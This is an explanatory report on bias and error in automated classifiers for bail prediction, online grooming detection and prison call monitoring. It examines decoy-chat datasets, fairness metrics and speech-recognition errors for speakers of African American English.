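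One case, for example, had keywords meaning "Mohammad", "cow slaughter", "cattle" and "recovered". To measure bias, the researchers selected cases with a Hindu or Muslim name among the keywords. They replaced only the name, using one from the other community, and recorded how much the predicted probability of refusal changed. The table shows what they call the fairness gap.

| Type of case | Fairness gap |
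|---|---|
| Theft | 0.48 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

This measure is based on demographic parity, which requires a classifier to predict an outcome equally often for each group: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. The gap is zero when parity is perfect.

An overall gap of 0.237 means that changing the name changed the predicted probability of refusal by about 24 percentage points on average, such as from 50% to 74%. That is a large effect for one word, and it shows that the tree relied heavily on names. It does not mean that judges refused bail to Muslims 24 points more often than to Hindus. It also isn't a difference in false positive rates, because the gap is calculated without regard to whether the predictions were correct.

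The gap also doesn't show which community the tree favoured. Suppose a Muslim name raises the probability of refusal by 24 points in one case and lowers it by 24 points in another. The average size of the change is 24 points, but the average probability of refusal is the same for both communities, so demographic parity holds.

Girhepuje and colleagues found apparent bias in different directions for different crimes. They tried other names in 11 murder cases where the tree had predicted that bail would be refused. Hindu names changed the prediction to "granted" 69 times and Muslim names 53 times, which they interpret as a bias in favour of Hindus. In three dowry cases where the tree had predicted that bail would be granted, Hindu names changed the prediction to "refused" 22 times and Muslim names 13 times, which they interpret as a bias against Hindus.

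Hindu names changed the prediction more often in both sets of cases, whatever the original prediction was. A simpler explanation for these counts may be that the researchers tried more Hindu names than Muslim ones, or that the tree had learned more distinctions among Hindu names. The researchers don't say how many names of each kind they tried, so readers can't convert the counts into rates.

The names the tree used also might not belong to the accused, because the keywords describe a topic that many cases share. Changing "Mohammad" to a Hindu name leaves "cow slaughter" in place, so the test will miss part of the bias if the tree uses that charge as a proxy for religion.

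Girhepuje and colleagues stress that their results do not indicate bias in India's judicial system. They point out that most people in Uttar Pradesh are Hindu, so the tree may have had more Hindu cases to learn from. To find out whether the judges were biased, researchers would have to compare decisions in cases with similar charges, evidence and criminal histories. The study doesn't make this comparison or report the tree's accuracy.

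### Teaching a model to ignore identity

Several of the same researchers later tried to make language models more consistent on a legal task other than bail prediction (Tripathi, Donakanti et al., 2024, *InSaAF*). They asked models whether a given law applied to a given act, such as whether the law on murder applied to someone who had planted a tree. They repeated each question with people of different religions, castes, regions or sexes, for about 74,000 questions in total.

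Their fairness score is the share of situations in which the model gives the same answer for every identity. A model can get a perfect score by always answering "no", and the original version of Meta's LLaMA-2 came close to doing this. Always answering "no" would also have been right about 93% of the time, because the correct answer was "yes" for only about 7% of the situations. The researchers therefore combined the fairness score, R, with the F1 score, F, in a "legal safety score" of 2RF/(R + F), which is close to zero if either R or F is. LLaMA-2's legal safety score was close to zero.

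Fine-tuning raised the combined score for both models tested, LLaMA and LLaMA-2. It worked about equally well whether or not the training questions mentioned identity, which suggests that the models became more consistent mainly by learning the task rather than by training on the same question with many different identities.

The fairness score is stricter when it compares more identities. If a model gave a different answer for a random 1% of identities, it would be consistent across two sexes about 98% of the time, but across 32 regions only about 72% of the time. The score also counts every inconsistency equally, whichever group it harms.

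The correct answers in this study came from the wording of the law and the invented situation, not from court records. Fine-tuning on these answers can teach a model that a person's caste is irrelevant to whether planting a tree is murder. A bail classifier, however, would have to learn from judges' past decisions, and the study doesn't show how to correct those labels if the decisions were biased.

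## Detecting grooming from the chats of convicted offenders

Researchers also depend on court outcomes for most of the examples they use to train classifiers to detect grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually. Much grooming now happens in online chats, and a classifier that recognised it early could alert a moderator before any abuse took place.

Such tools are needed. *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation* (Cook, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) reports that UK police recorded over 5,000 offences of sexual communication with a child in 2021, up more than 70% in three years. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh estimate that online sexual abuse and exploitation affects 300 million children a year, according to Undark's *To Curb Online Sexual Abuse of Children, Experts Look to AI*. Offenders can also move quickly. One Finnish offender,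 who targeted 14 girls, took an average of three days to contact a girl, win her trust and ask for a photo or a meeting.

### Adults posing as children

Nearly all the public examples of grooming come from Perverted Justice, an American group whose volunteers, known as decoys, posed as children in chat rooms. When an adult tried to solicit a decoy, the group saved the chat as evidence for the police, and later published it if the adult was convicted. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka, 2012) reports 505 convictions by February 2010, and the group eventually claimed more than 600.

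Researchers use chats between offenders and decoys because they can rarely get chats with real children. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) point out in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* that in many countries, including Germany, it is illegal to obtain sexual chats involving children outside a criminal investigation. Police forces are also reluctant to release case files. Researchers can share the decoy chats because no child is involved.

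The labels have an advantage over those in gang databases or lie detection because the chat is itself evidence of the offence. But Gupta and colleagues could not check whether the published logs were complete. Critics have also accused some volunteers of entrapment, and the television series *To Catch a Predator* humiliated suspects who had not yet been convicted.

### Joining the chats to harmless ones

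A classifier also needs examples of harmless chats. In 2012 the organisers of PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions, combined Perverted Justice chats with logs from IRC, a system of online chat channels, and Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. The resulting dataset, PAN12, has about 222,000 chat segments, 2.58% of them grooming. Some of the harmless segments are cybersex between consenting adults, so a classifier can't do well just by flagging sexual words.

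PAN's organisers ranked entrants in *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* on how well they identified predators, using F0.5, a version of the F1 score that gives precision more weight than recall. The winning team scored 0.93.

The segments in PAN12 are short and out of order, so researchers can't use them to measure how early in a chat a classifier would detect grooming. Vogt and colleagues therefore built PANC, which combines 497 complete Perverted Justice chats with harmless segments from PAN12. They also cut the complete chats into segments to measure accuracy.

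| | Grooming | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Perverted Justice | IRC and Omegle |
| Segments | 3,179 | 29,331 |
| Average length | 64 messages | 36 messages |
| Participants | An offender and a decoy | Mostly strangers |

As in the gang and courtroom data, the two sets of examples were sampled differently. Their length, platform and period all give a classifier clues. The grooming chats took place on services such as Yahoo Instant Messenger and MySpace, and the Perverted Justice chats go back to 2003, while Omegle opened only in 2009.

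The most serious gap is the shortage of harmless chats between people who know each other well. Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* that the harmless chats tend to come from places where strangers meet, not from families, friends or couples. Vogt and colleagues give two excerpts from grooming chats that their largest model flagged, although either could have come from an ordinary chat between lovers. With few chats between couples among its harmless examples, the model had little reason to learn that affection is usually innocent.

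Offenders also spend much of their time on small talk. Cook and colleagues had two forensic psychology experts label 6,771 messages that offenders had sent to decoys. Only 18% of the messages were about sex. One offender asked, "how was your spring break?" In PAN12 and PANC, a segment made up entirely of such questions is still labeled grooming because an offender wrote it.

Informal spelling can mislead a classifier too. When Cook and colleagues trained a model to recognise the tactics in these messages, it seemed to rely too heavily on "kool" and "sure" as signs that an offender was encouraging a child. Offenders often opened with "asl?", meaning "age, sex, location?", but the young Chicagoans in the gang study used "asl" to mean "as hell". A classifier trained on the decoy chats might confuse the two, though nobody seems to have tested this.

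Ordinary test results would not expose these faults. After each new message, Vogt and colleagues' system classifies the latest 50 messages as grooming or not. It raises a warning when about half of its last ten results are positive. The best version had a recall of 96% and a precision of 82%, and its median warning on the complete grooming chats came after 18 messages. But the test chats came from the same sources as the training chats. The researchers also had no complete harmless chats, so they couldn't measure how often a long friendship would set off a warning. They did not consider the system ready for use.

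### How decoys differ from children

Every grooming chat in PAN12 and PANC has a decoy on one side. Vogt and colleagues' classifier takes both sides as input, so it may learn how adults write when they imitate children. According to Cook and colleagues, decoys did not make the first contact or bring up sex, but Chehbouni and colleagues write that decoys often tried to get the offender to be explicit and arrange a meeting. Both can be true, since a decoy could wait for the offender to bring up sex and then keep the chat going when a child might have left.

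Earlier linguistic research cited by Vogt and colleagues found that the decoy chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion seen in real cases. Decoys who want a conviction have little reason to resist, so they are less likely to draw the threats that a resisting child may face. A classifier trained on decoy chats could therefore miss some of the most dangerous conversations.

Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, compared the chats that offenders had with decoys, police officers and real victims. They trained a separate model on each kind of chat to predict how many of twelve grooming tactics, such as flattery or demands for secrecy, appeared in three consecutive messages. For the highest-risk passages, the average squared error was 9.1 in chats with victims, 7.8 with decoys and 6.6 with police. Many of the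 passages that the models scored too low contained no explicit sexual language.

Across all passages, however, the three errors were close, at 3.4, 3.2 and 3.6. A follow-up study, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025), gave a different ranking. Its models sorted passages into three levels of risk, with an overall F1 score of about 0.68 for victims' chats and 0.59 for decoys'. Words outside the models' vocabulary, such as misspellings and abbreviations, made up 31% of the decoy chats and 21% of the victims'.

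The two studies show that decoy chats differ from victims' chats, but not how much the difference matters in practice. Testing that would require training a model on decoy chats and testing it on victims' chats, but each model was tested only on the kind of chat it was trained on. All the chats involved offenders, so neither study could measure false positives.

### Fixing the false positive rate at 1%

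Unusually for this field, Chehbouni and colleagues ask what happens to people whom a classifier wrongly flags. They point out that the training data for a real system would often come from convictions, and that some groups are over-represented in prison. They "could imagine" a model linking a group's vernacular to predatory behaviour. They also worry about sex workers, LGBTQI+ people and people who date online, whose innocent chats may be sexual or intimate. They raise these as concerns but did not measure error rates for any of these groups.

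Their remedy is to raise the classifier's threshold until it flags only 1% of harmless segments. They tested this on PANC with two versions of a logistic classifier, one trained on chats gathered in one place and the other trained with federated learning. In federated learning, each user's device trains the model on its own chats and shares only the resulting changes.

| Version | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
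|---|---|---|---|
| Central, original threshold | 7% | 95% | 62% |
| Central, stricter threshold | 1% | 83% | 88% |
| Federated, original threshold | 3% | 85% | 79% |
| Federated, stricter threshold | 1% | 78% | 89% |

The stricter threshold makes the central version miss 17 of every 100 grooming segments instead of 5. Cook and colleagues argue that in a working system a missed case is worse than a false alarm, because it may leave a child in danger. This is a strong argument for a sensitive classifier if a flag only leads a trained person to read the chat, but a weaker one if the flag goes straight to the police. Chehbouni and colleagues say police should never use such a system directly.

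The reported precision is also higher than should be expected in practice. About a tenth of PANC's segments are grooming. Where grooming is much rarer, most flags would be wrong even at a 1% false positive rate. Chehbouni and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same test data they reported results on, so the false positive rate could be higher on new chats.

A limit on the overall false positive rate doesn't ensure a low rate for each group. Suppose the limit is 1% and speakers of one dialect write 5% of the harmless chats. A classifier could flag 10% of their harmless chats and about 0.5% of everyone else's and still meet the limit, even though theirs would be about 20 times as likely to be flagged.

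### Amanda and the Norwegian police

Some companies already use grooming classifiers. Patrick Bours, a professor of information security at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and his colleagues developed one called Amanda. They named it in memory of Amanda Todd, a Canadian teenager who killed herself in 2012 after years of online extortion. One customer is MovieStarPlanet, a Danish online game for children and teenagers with 10 million active users a month.

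According to Undark, Amanda gives each conversation a risk score and updates it with every message. Bours gives the example of a score of seven, which might rise to nine after the message "Are you home alone, sweetie?" When the score reaches a threshold, the system deletes messages and alerts the customer's moderators. A moderator can decide that the chat is harmless, block the user or, in a serious case, have the company contact the authorities.

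Human review makes a false accusation less likely, but it comes after the software has deleted messages. Bours and his colleagues say that Amanda detected predatory conversations within an average of 40 messages in a 2019 test. Undark notes that nobody has independently verified Amanda's accuracy.

The developers first trained Amanda on millions of messages between offenders and people posing as children, then added customer data. The final dataset had about 28,000 conversations by about 50,000 authors, hundreds of whom were predators. If the customer data includes harmless chats from children's games, it could fill part of the gap in PAN12 and PANC.

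In 2023 the Innlandet Police District in eastern Norway agreed to let the developers train Amanda on the chats of offenders who were investigated and charged. These chats should show how real children respond and how offenders threaten them. They should also be more recent than the decoy chats, many of which are over 15 years old.

The agreement also introduces a new kind of selection, because a chat can enter the training data only if somebody discovers the abuse, the police investigate and the case reaches prosecution. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that victims often trust their abuser and may not realise what is happening. Patient, affectionate offenders may therefore be under-represented. A single district may also have few offenders, so one offender with many victims could supply a large share of the chats. Amanda might then learn that person's habits, much as the Texas classifier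 may have learned those of its twelve accounts.

If people in the district were quicker to report or prosecute offenders from some groups, those groups' ways of writing would be over-represented as well. Undark does not break down the offenders by language or background, so the agreement alone is not enough to tell whether Amanda treats any group unfairly.

### The missing audit

No published audit of a grooming classifier appears to compare false positives by dialect, ethnicity, age or first language. In *Toward Integrated Solutions*, An, Silva and colleagues (2025) review grooming research up to December 2025. They warn that models trained mainly on English may raise false alarms or miss grooming in other languages and cultures.

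The nearest equivalent is a study of how well a commercial child-safety product, Tuteliq Detect, recognises six other kinds of harm, including bullying and romance scams. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested it on 2,332 artificial messages and conversations. The false positive rate was 1.3% in English and 4.3% in text originally written in Ukrainian, though the margins of error overlap slightly. All seven false positives in the original Ukrainian text were harmful examples edited to be harmless. The system flagged none of the harmless examples in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, but there were so few that the true false positive rate could be as high as 7.6%.

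An audit for grooming would need similar pairs of harmful and harmless chats. Sabadin and colleagues suggest as an example the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which might come from an adult stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming in any language. Speakers of different dialects could also write their own versions of each chat to give auditors matched pairs.

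The audit would also need complete, real chats between children and their relatives, friends, coaches and partners, with each writer's age, ethnicity, dialect and first language. It would need many of these chats, because at a 1% false positive rate, 100 harmless chats would produce only about one flag. Auditors would need about 2,300 harmless chats from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

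Such data would be hard to collect without invading children's privacy. But measuring false positives requires only harmless chats, so most of the audit could avoid the legal restrictions that led researchers to use decoys. Sexual messages between teenagers would still fall under those restrictions, and a classifier may be especially likely to mistake them for grooming.

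## Automated monitoring of prisoners' calls and messages

US jails and prisons record millions of prisoners' phone calls. Staff can listen to only a fraction of them, so companies sell software that searches the rest for signs of crime, violence or self-harm. A speech-recognition program must first turn each call into text, which few of the classifiers described so far needed, and any mistakes it makes end up in the text being searched.

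### How the systems work

LEO Technologies, a company founded by former police officers, has marketed a system called Verus since 2017, according to The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards*. Verus connects to a jail's existing phone service. Amazon's speech-recognition service transcribes the calls, and Verus searches the transcripts for keywords and alerts staff when it finds one. Investigators can add keywords as a case develops.

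A keyword list is a simple text classifier. Each listed word has enough weight to pass the threshold by itself, and every other word has a weight of zero. The people who write the list decide which words count as suspicious, rather than training a model on labels, so arrest records can't distort the weights directly.

Securus Technologies, a large prison phone company, has trained its own models on recorded calls. Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes* reports that the company's president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review in late 2025 that the models can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* reports that Securus began building these tools in 2023 and trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. Securus has been piloting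 a broader model for about a year at places it won't name. The software can also analyse video calls, texts and emails. It flags suspicious conversations, and human agents decide whether to act.

Neither report explains how the models learned to recognise when someone was contemplating a crime. Training on prison calls could have one advantage over the grooming datasets, because the harmless and suspicious examples would come from the same callers. As with the Barnes tweets, dialect alone would then be a poor clue. But if Securus labelled calls as suspicious because they had led to an investigation, the labels would depend on whose calls staff chose to check. Prisoners are also already an unrepresentative sample of offenders.

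*AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, a July 2025 press release from Britain's Ministry of Justice, describes a tool that scans written messages on phones seized from prisoners. It flags messages that may concern violence, escapes or smuggling, including messages in code. In trials, it analysed over 8.6 million messages from 33,000 phones.

Monitoring written messages avoids speech-recognition errors, but software may have trouble telling a code word from slang it has rarely seen. The press release gives no error rate. If nearly all the messages were innocent, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 8,600 were wrongly flagged.

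### How well machines transcribe Black speakers

Researchers measure transcription errors with the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of words the software replaces, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number the speaker said. If someone says "he a delivery man" and the transcript reads "he's Larry, man", two words are wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 3/4, or 75%.

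*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam et al., 2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The researchers matched 2,141 excerpts from each group by the speaker's age and sex and the length of the excerpt. The average error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers, and 41% for Black men. The error rate exceeded 50%, one possible threshold for calling a transcript unusable, in 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

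To find out whether vocabulary or pronunciation was responsible, the researchers compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white people. The gap remained. Amazon's system had an error rate of 18% for Black speakers and 8% for white speakers, so pronunciation or rhythm must explain much of the difference.

The Black speakers came from the eastern United States and the white speakers from California, which could have affected the results. But errors rose with the number of African American English (AAE) features in a person's speech. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the rates for white speakers at the two Californian sites. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) describes one likely cause of errors, the dropping of a final consonant, which makes "cold" sound like "coal".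 It also cites evidence that habitual "be" raises error rates, so grammar probably contributes too.

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2020, but the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers hasn't reliably closed. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests from 2022 in which Amazon's system made only slightly more errors for Black speakers than for white ones, but the tests had just four speakers per group, all reading single words in a fixed sentence. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine newer models on about 26,000 recordings of people in the US reading the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine.

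| Study and system | Speech | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, average of five systems | Interviews | 35% | 19% |
| Koenecke and colleagues, Amazon | Identical short phrases | 18% | 8% |
| Scott and colleagues, Amazon | Word lists | 9% | 7% |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Prompts read aloud | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 | Prompts read aloud | 10.2% | 9.4% |

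Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate of the nine models for Black speakers, yet its error rate for them was three times its rate for white speakers. For Whisper-large-v3, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation, so the table can't show how much the gap has changed since 2020.

Progress alone may not remove such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. The gap between standard and minority accents clearly narrowed on only two of the datasets. Most of the speakers had English as a second language, and the study didn't cover AAE.

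### Bad lines and unusual words

A prison call is harder to transcribe than a good recording. In the noisiest conditions that Ginjala and colleagues tested, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's overall error rate rose from 4.7% to 7.4%. When they blanked out 30% of the audio, it reached 34%. Blanking reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest ethnic-group error rates in every model, because transcripts became bad for every group. A poor phone line might therefore make error rates more equal across groups without making the transcripts more reliable.

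Some transcription models also invent words. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed one Indian-accented speaker's "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". Because the sentence is fluent, a reader has no obvious reason to check it against the recording.

The closest evidence on keyword searches comes from police radio. In *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared transcripts from three speech-recognition systems with human transcripts of 25,893 transmissions in Baltimore. The best system, Whisper-large-v2, had an error rate of 48%, and its successor, Whisper-large-v3, had an error rate of 60%. Whisper-large-v2 often missed police terms, such as "adam" for the letter A and the numbers in radio codes, which were the words the researchers most wanted to count.

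After Molloy and colleagues trained the software further on police radio, it still missed words that are rare in ordinary recordings. Prisoners' slang and nicknames are also rare in such recordings and may cause the same difficulty. A system could then have a respectable average error rate but do badly on the words investigators search for. However, the study did not compare speakers by race, and police radio differs from phone calls in both sound and vocabulary.

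### Court reporters make similar errors

Human listeners don't necessarily do better. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested court reporters in Philadelphia, who write the official record of what people say in court. Jones and Kalbfeld describe the experiment in a blog post of the same name. Nine speakers of African American English (AAE) recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The researchers played each sentence twice to 27 working court reporters, about a third of the city's official pool, and asked them to write it down and then paraphrase it.

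Court reporters must pass a test at 95% accuracy, but the test is mainly based on the speech of lawyers and judges. On the African American English (AAE) sentences, the reporters transcribed 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the full sentences correctly. In 31% of the sentences, their errors changed who did something, what happened, or when or where it happened. They understood even less, correctly paraphrasing at most a third of the sentences.

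The "Larry" transcript above is one of the reporters' errors. Another reporter transcribed "been got home", which means "got home a long time ago", as "Ben got home". A monitoring system that made the same mistake would record a nonexistent person named Ben as an associate of the prisoner.

The sentences used AAE grammar unusually often, so these figures probably overstate the error rate in ordinary testimony, but the reporters said the sound was better than in court. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones, and some stressed that they didn't talk like the speakers. As with the annotators of toxicity data, knowledge of the dialect seems to matter more than race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the researchers oppose using interpreters for AAE speakers and want certification to test reporters' accuracy in the dialect.

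### From a wrong word to an accusation

In the experiment, a court reporter transcribed "he don't be in that neighborhood" as "We going to be in this neighborhood". Suppose a prisoner says the original sentence to his sister on the phone, the software makes the same error, and "neighborhood" is on the keyword list because of a recent shooting. The call would match the list even if the transcript were correct. But with the error, the analyst would read that the prisoner and his friends plan to go there, when he was telling his sister that someone else usually stays away.

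An analyst who plays the recording may catch the error, but one who doesn't know the dialect can make the same mistake as the software, especially with the wrong transcript on the screen. Many of the court reporters assumed from the voices alone that the speakers were criminals. If the analyst believes the transcript, staff might question the prisoner or search his cell, and police might visit his sister, who isn't in custody and only answered the phone.

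A correct transcript can also mislead a reader. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal that depended on the meaning of "he finna shoot me". The judge thought the sentence could refer to the past because it had no form of "to be". In African American English, a speaker can drop "is" but not "was", so the sentence could only mean that he was about to shoot.

At least one real transcription error has falsely suggested a crime. In *Lost in Translation* (Sanford, 2026), the linguist Sharese King describes a transcript that wrongly showed a speaker of Jamaican Creole admitting to having a weapon. The error was found only because a transcriber who spoke Creole happened to review the file.

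That case didn't involve automated monitoring, and no comparable case involving Verus is publicly known. Alger (2021) argues in *More Than What Meets the Ear* that a faulty court transcript can violate a defendant's right to due process because appeals depend on the transcript. Errors in an alert may be harder to discover than errors in a transcript, because a prisoner or relative may never learn that an alert led to an investigation, whereas a defendant knows the transcript exists.

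But poor transcription doesn't necessarily produce more flags, because it can also hide keywords. Suppose callers in Groups A and B each use keywords innocently 10,000 times a month. The software transcribes 92% of them correctly for Group A and 82% for Group B, in line with Amazon's results on identical phrases. It also wrongly transcribes other words as keywords 450 times for Group A and 900 times for Group B.

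| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent keywords transcribed correctly | 9,200 | 8,200 |
| Other words mistaken for keywords | 450 | 900 |
| Innocent matches in total | 9,650 | 9,100 |

Group B has slightly fewer innocent matches, but nearly 10% of them contain a keyword that nobody said, compared with less than 5% in Group A. The surrounding text is also less reliable for Group B.

The missed words matter most when a caller needs help. If errors were independent, software with the same accuracy would get all four words of "want to hurt myself" right 72% of the time for Group A and 45% of the time for Group B. An alert for that phrase would therefore miss more than half of the Group B callers who said it.

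### LEO's claim to be unbiased

In a fact sheet, LEO Technologies describes Verus as a "non-biased, objective tool" because it searches the words in a transcript and ignores the caller's identity. Investigators can search by name, date or keyword, but not by race, ethnicity, religion or any other protected characteristic.

Leaving race out of the search terms prevents the most direct form of discrimination, since nobody can ask Verus for every call by a Black prisoner. But the results can still depend on a speaker's identity, because the accuracy of the transcript does, as Koenecke's test with identical phrases showed. Amazon has updated its software since that test, and nobody appears to have published a test of Verus on prison calls by race or dialect.

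Keywords can single out a group even when the transcript is perfect. LEO says that Verus searches for Spanish words, not Spanish speakers, but few people who don't speak Spanish use Spanish words on the phone. In Suffolk County, New York, officials searched for "mara", which can mean a gang or a group of friends, according to a Thomson Reuters Foundation investigation in The Japan Times. A prisoner who mentioned his "mara", meaning his friends, could set off an alert, while one who said "my friends" in English would not.

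The consequences of such a match depend on local history. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the investigation that law enforcement in Suffolk had wrongly labelled Latino men as gang members before. The county did not respond to this criticism.

The fact sheet also contradicts itself on whether the technology considers only words or also volume and tone. If it considers volume and tone, differences in how people speak could affect the results even when the words are identical.

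LEO's claim is strongest when a keyword comes from the facts of a particular crime. In one of its examples, investigators looking for a missing student added "truck" to the list after a tip about a truck. The word has no special connection to any group, and it came from evidence about the case rather than a theory about how criminals talk. Another alert used "real life", which LEO calls a common term in sex trafficking. It is also an ordinary phrase, so the alert could flag many unrelated calls.

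### Searches beyond violent crime

Suffolk's sheriff asked the US government for $700,000 for the system, calling it a key tool against gangs and violent crime. The Japan Times investigation, based on public records, found that the jail was eventually scanning as many as 600,000 minutes of calls a month for a much wider range of subjects. Deputies regularly circulated lists of prisoners whom Verus had flagged for illegally claiming unemployment benefits. In another flagged call, a prisoner told his father that the jail was covering up a COVID-19 outbreak and talked about contacting the media. Nearly a dozen jail staff and LEO employees received a report on the call.

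In Calhoun County, Alabama, officials used Verus to look for calls in which prisoners praised the jail's cleanliness, hoping to use the calls to fight lawsuits. LEO's chief operating officer mentioned this in a sales pitch to the jail in Cook County, Illinois. Emails and contracts from eight states also show searches for calls that mentioned the Spanish word for "lawyer".

LEO promises in its fact sheet that retired officers and an auditing system ensure that every search rests on probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Alabama search is hard to reconcile with that promise, because praise for a clean jail is not evidence of a crime. Stephanie Krent, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, said such searches stretched the limits of what prisons may do. US courts have allowed broad surveillance of prisoners for safety and crime prevention, but she argued that protecting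 officials' reputations is not a legitimate goal.

These uses also increase the number of people an error can affect. Someone who has never committed a violent offence may still discuss benefits, illness or a lawyer with a relative in jail. Suffolk's documents show that more than two dozen law enforcement and immigration agencies and divisions received intelligence from Verus.

LEO says Verus can't monitor calls to lawyers, because prisoners register their lawyers' numbers separately. The Marshall Project reports that lawsuits in several states have accused Securus of recording privileged calls. Securus settled some of the lawsuits and denied recording privileged calls on purpose.

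### Successes and missing error rates

Officials and vendors say the software has helped solve crimes and prevent suicides. After a three-year-old girl was kidnapped from a birthday party, investigators used witness accounts to set an alert for "candy". According to LEO, the alert flagged a call indicating that a suspect had bought candy before the kidnapping, which eventually led to a murder charge and the discovery of the girl's body. The alert for "truck" flagged a call in which a prisoner discussed the missing student, and the call helped police arrest a suspect and find her remains. LEO also says Verus was involved in 88 suicide-prevention incidents in 2019. Kevin Catalina, the undersheriff who helped run the Suffolk programme, said it had prevented suicides and violent crimes and uncovered human trafficking.

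The two murder investigations are good evidence that a keyword search can find an important call that staff would have missed, but they don't show how many innocent calls about candy or trucks investigators read first. The suicide figure is also hard to interpret, because LEO doesn't explain what counts as an incident or how many people would have been in danger without the alert.

Suffolk's figures come closest to a measure of performance. Between April 2019 and May 2020, Verus monitored more than 2.5 million calls, which led to 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one for every 26,000 calls. The published figures aren't enough to calculate the system's precision, because they don't include how many calls it flagged or how many of those flags were correct. An "actionable" report might also be wrong, or concern something as minor as a contraband phone.

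Securus says its tools have helped to stop trafficking, smuggling and gang activity, but it gave no specific examples, according to Scripps News. Software that looks for crimes people are only contemplating is especially hard to check, because if staff step in and no crime follows, they may have prevented one or the prisoner may never have intended one. A company that counted every such case as a success would be counting false positives as evidence that the software works.

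LEO says it has let outside academics, notably at the University of Southern California, analyse how effective Verus is. Its fact sheet gives no recall, precision or false positive rate, overall or by group. Measuring all three would require staff to check a random sample of unflagged calls as well as the flagged ones, to find what the system had missed.

### Voice identification and new contracts

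More agencies are buying such tools. Ohio's legislature set aside $1 million in its 2025 budget for software to transcribe and analyse all prisoners' calls, starting in 2026. In August 2026 the sheriff of Orleans Parish, Louisiana, signed a contract with another company, Bancroft Global, for software to monitor calls from the parish jail. The sheriff hopes it will reveal criminal networks and deputies who smuggle in contraband, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026).

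In an older fact sheet, LEO stressed that Verus was not a biometric tool. In July 2026 the company launched Verus Voice AI, which identifies callers by their voices. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) reports that LEO presents it mainly as a way to catch prisoners who use someone else's phone PIN, and says that qualified staff will review every finding. But on its product page, LEO also invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search all recorded conversations for a match. That could include the voices of relatives and friends outside prison.

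Identifying voices might prevent some false accusations. If a prisoner borrows another prisoner's PIN, a keyword alert can wrongly identify the PIN's owner as the speaker. A correct voice match would clear the owner, but a false match would attribute the words to a prisoner who never made the call.

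## How language models judge speakers of a dialect

A keyword list contains only the associations its authors put there. Many developers now instead build classifiers on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict words in huge collections of text, much of it from the web. Some developers fine-tune the model on labelled examples, and others describe the category in a prompt and ask whether a message belongs to it. Either way, the classifier inherits what the model has learned, including any association in that text between African American English (AAE) and crime or anger, so it could be biased against the dialect before developers give it any police records.

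Language models also encode dialect clearly. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine open models the same reasoning problems in AAE and in Standard American English (SAE), then trained a logistic classifier to tell the dialects apart using only each model's internal activations at the point where it answers. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time for every model. A fine-tuned language model could therefore attach a weight to the dialect as a whole, whereas the invented threat classifier had to learn a weight for "finna" from scratch. Yang didn't test whether a classifier trained on arrest labels would weight dialect in this way.

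### The same statement in two dialects

Linguists study attitudes to speech with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) and called it matched guise probing. They tested 12 versions of five models (GPT2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT3.5 and GPT4). These models are now out of date, but later studies still use the method. Most of the details below come from the longer preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).

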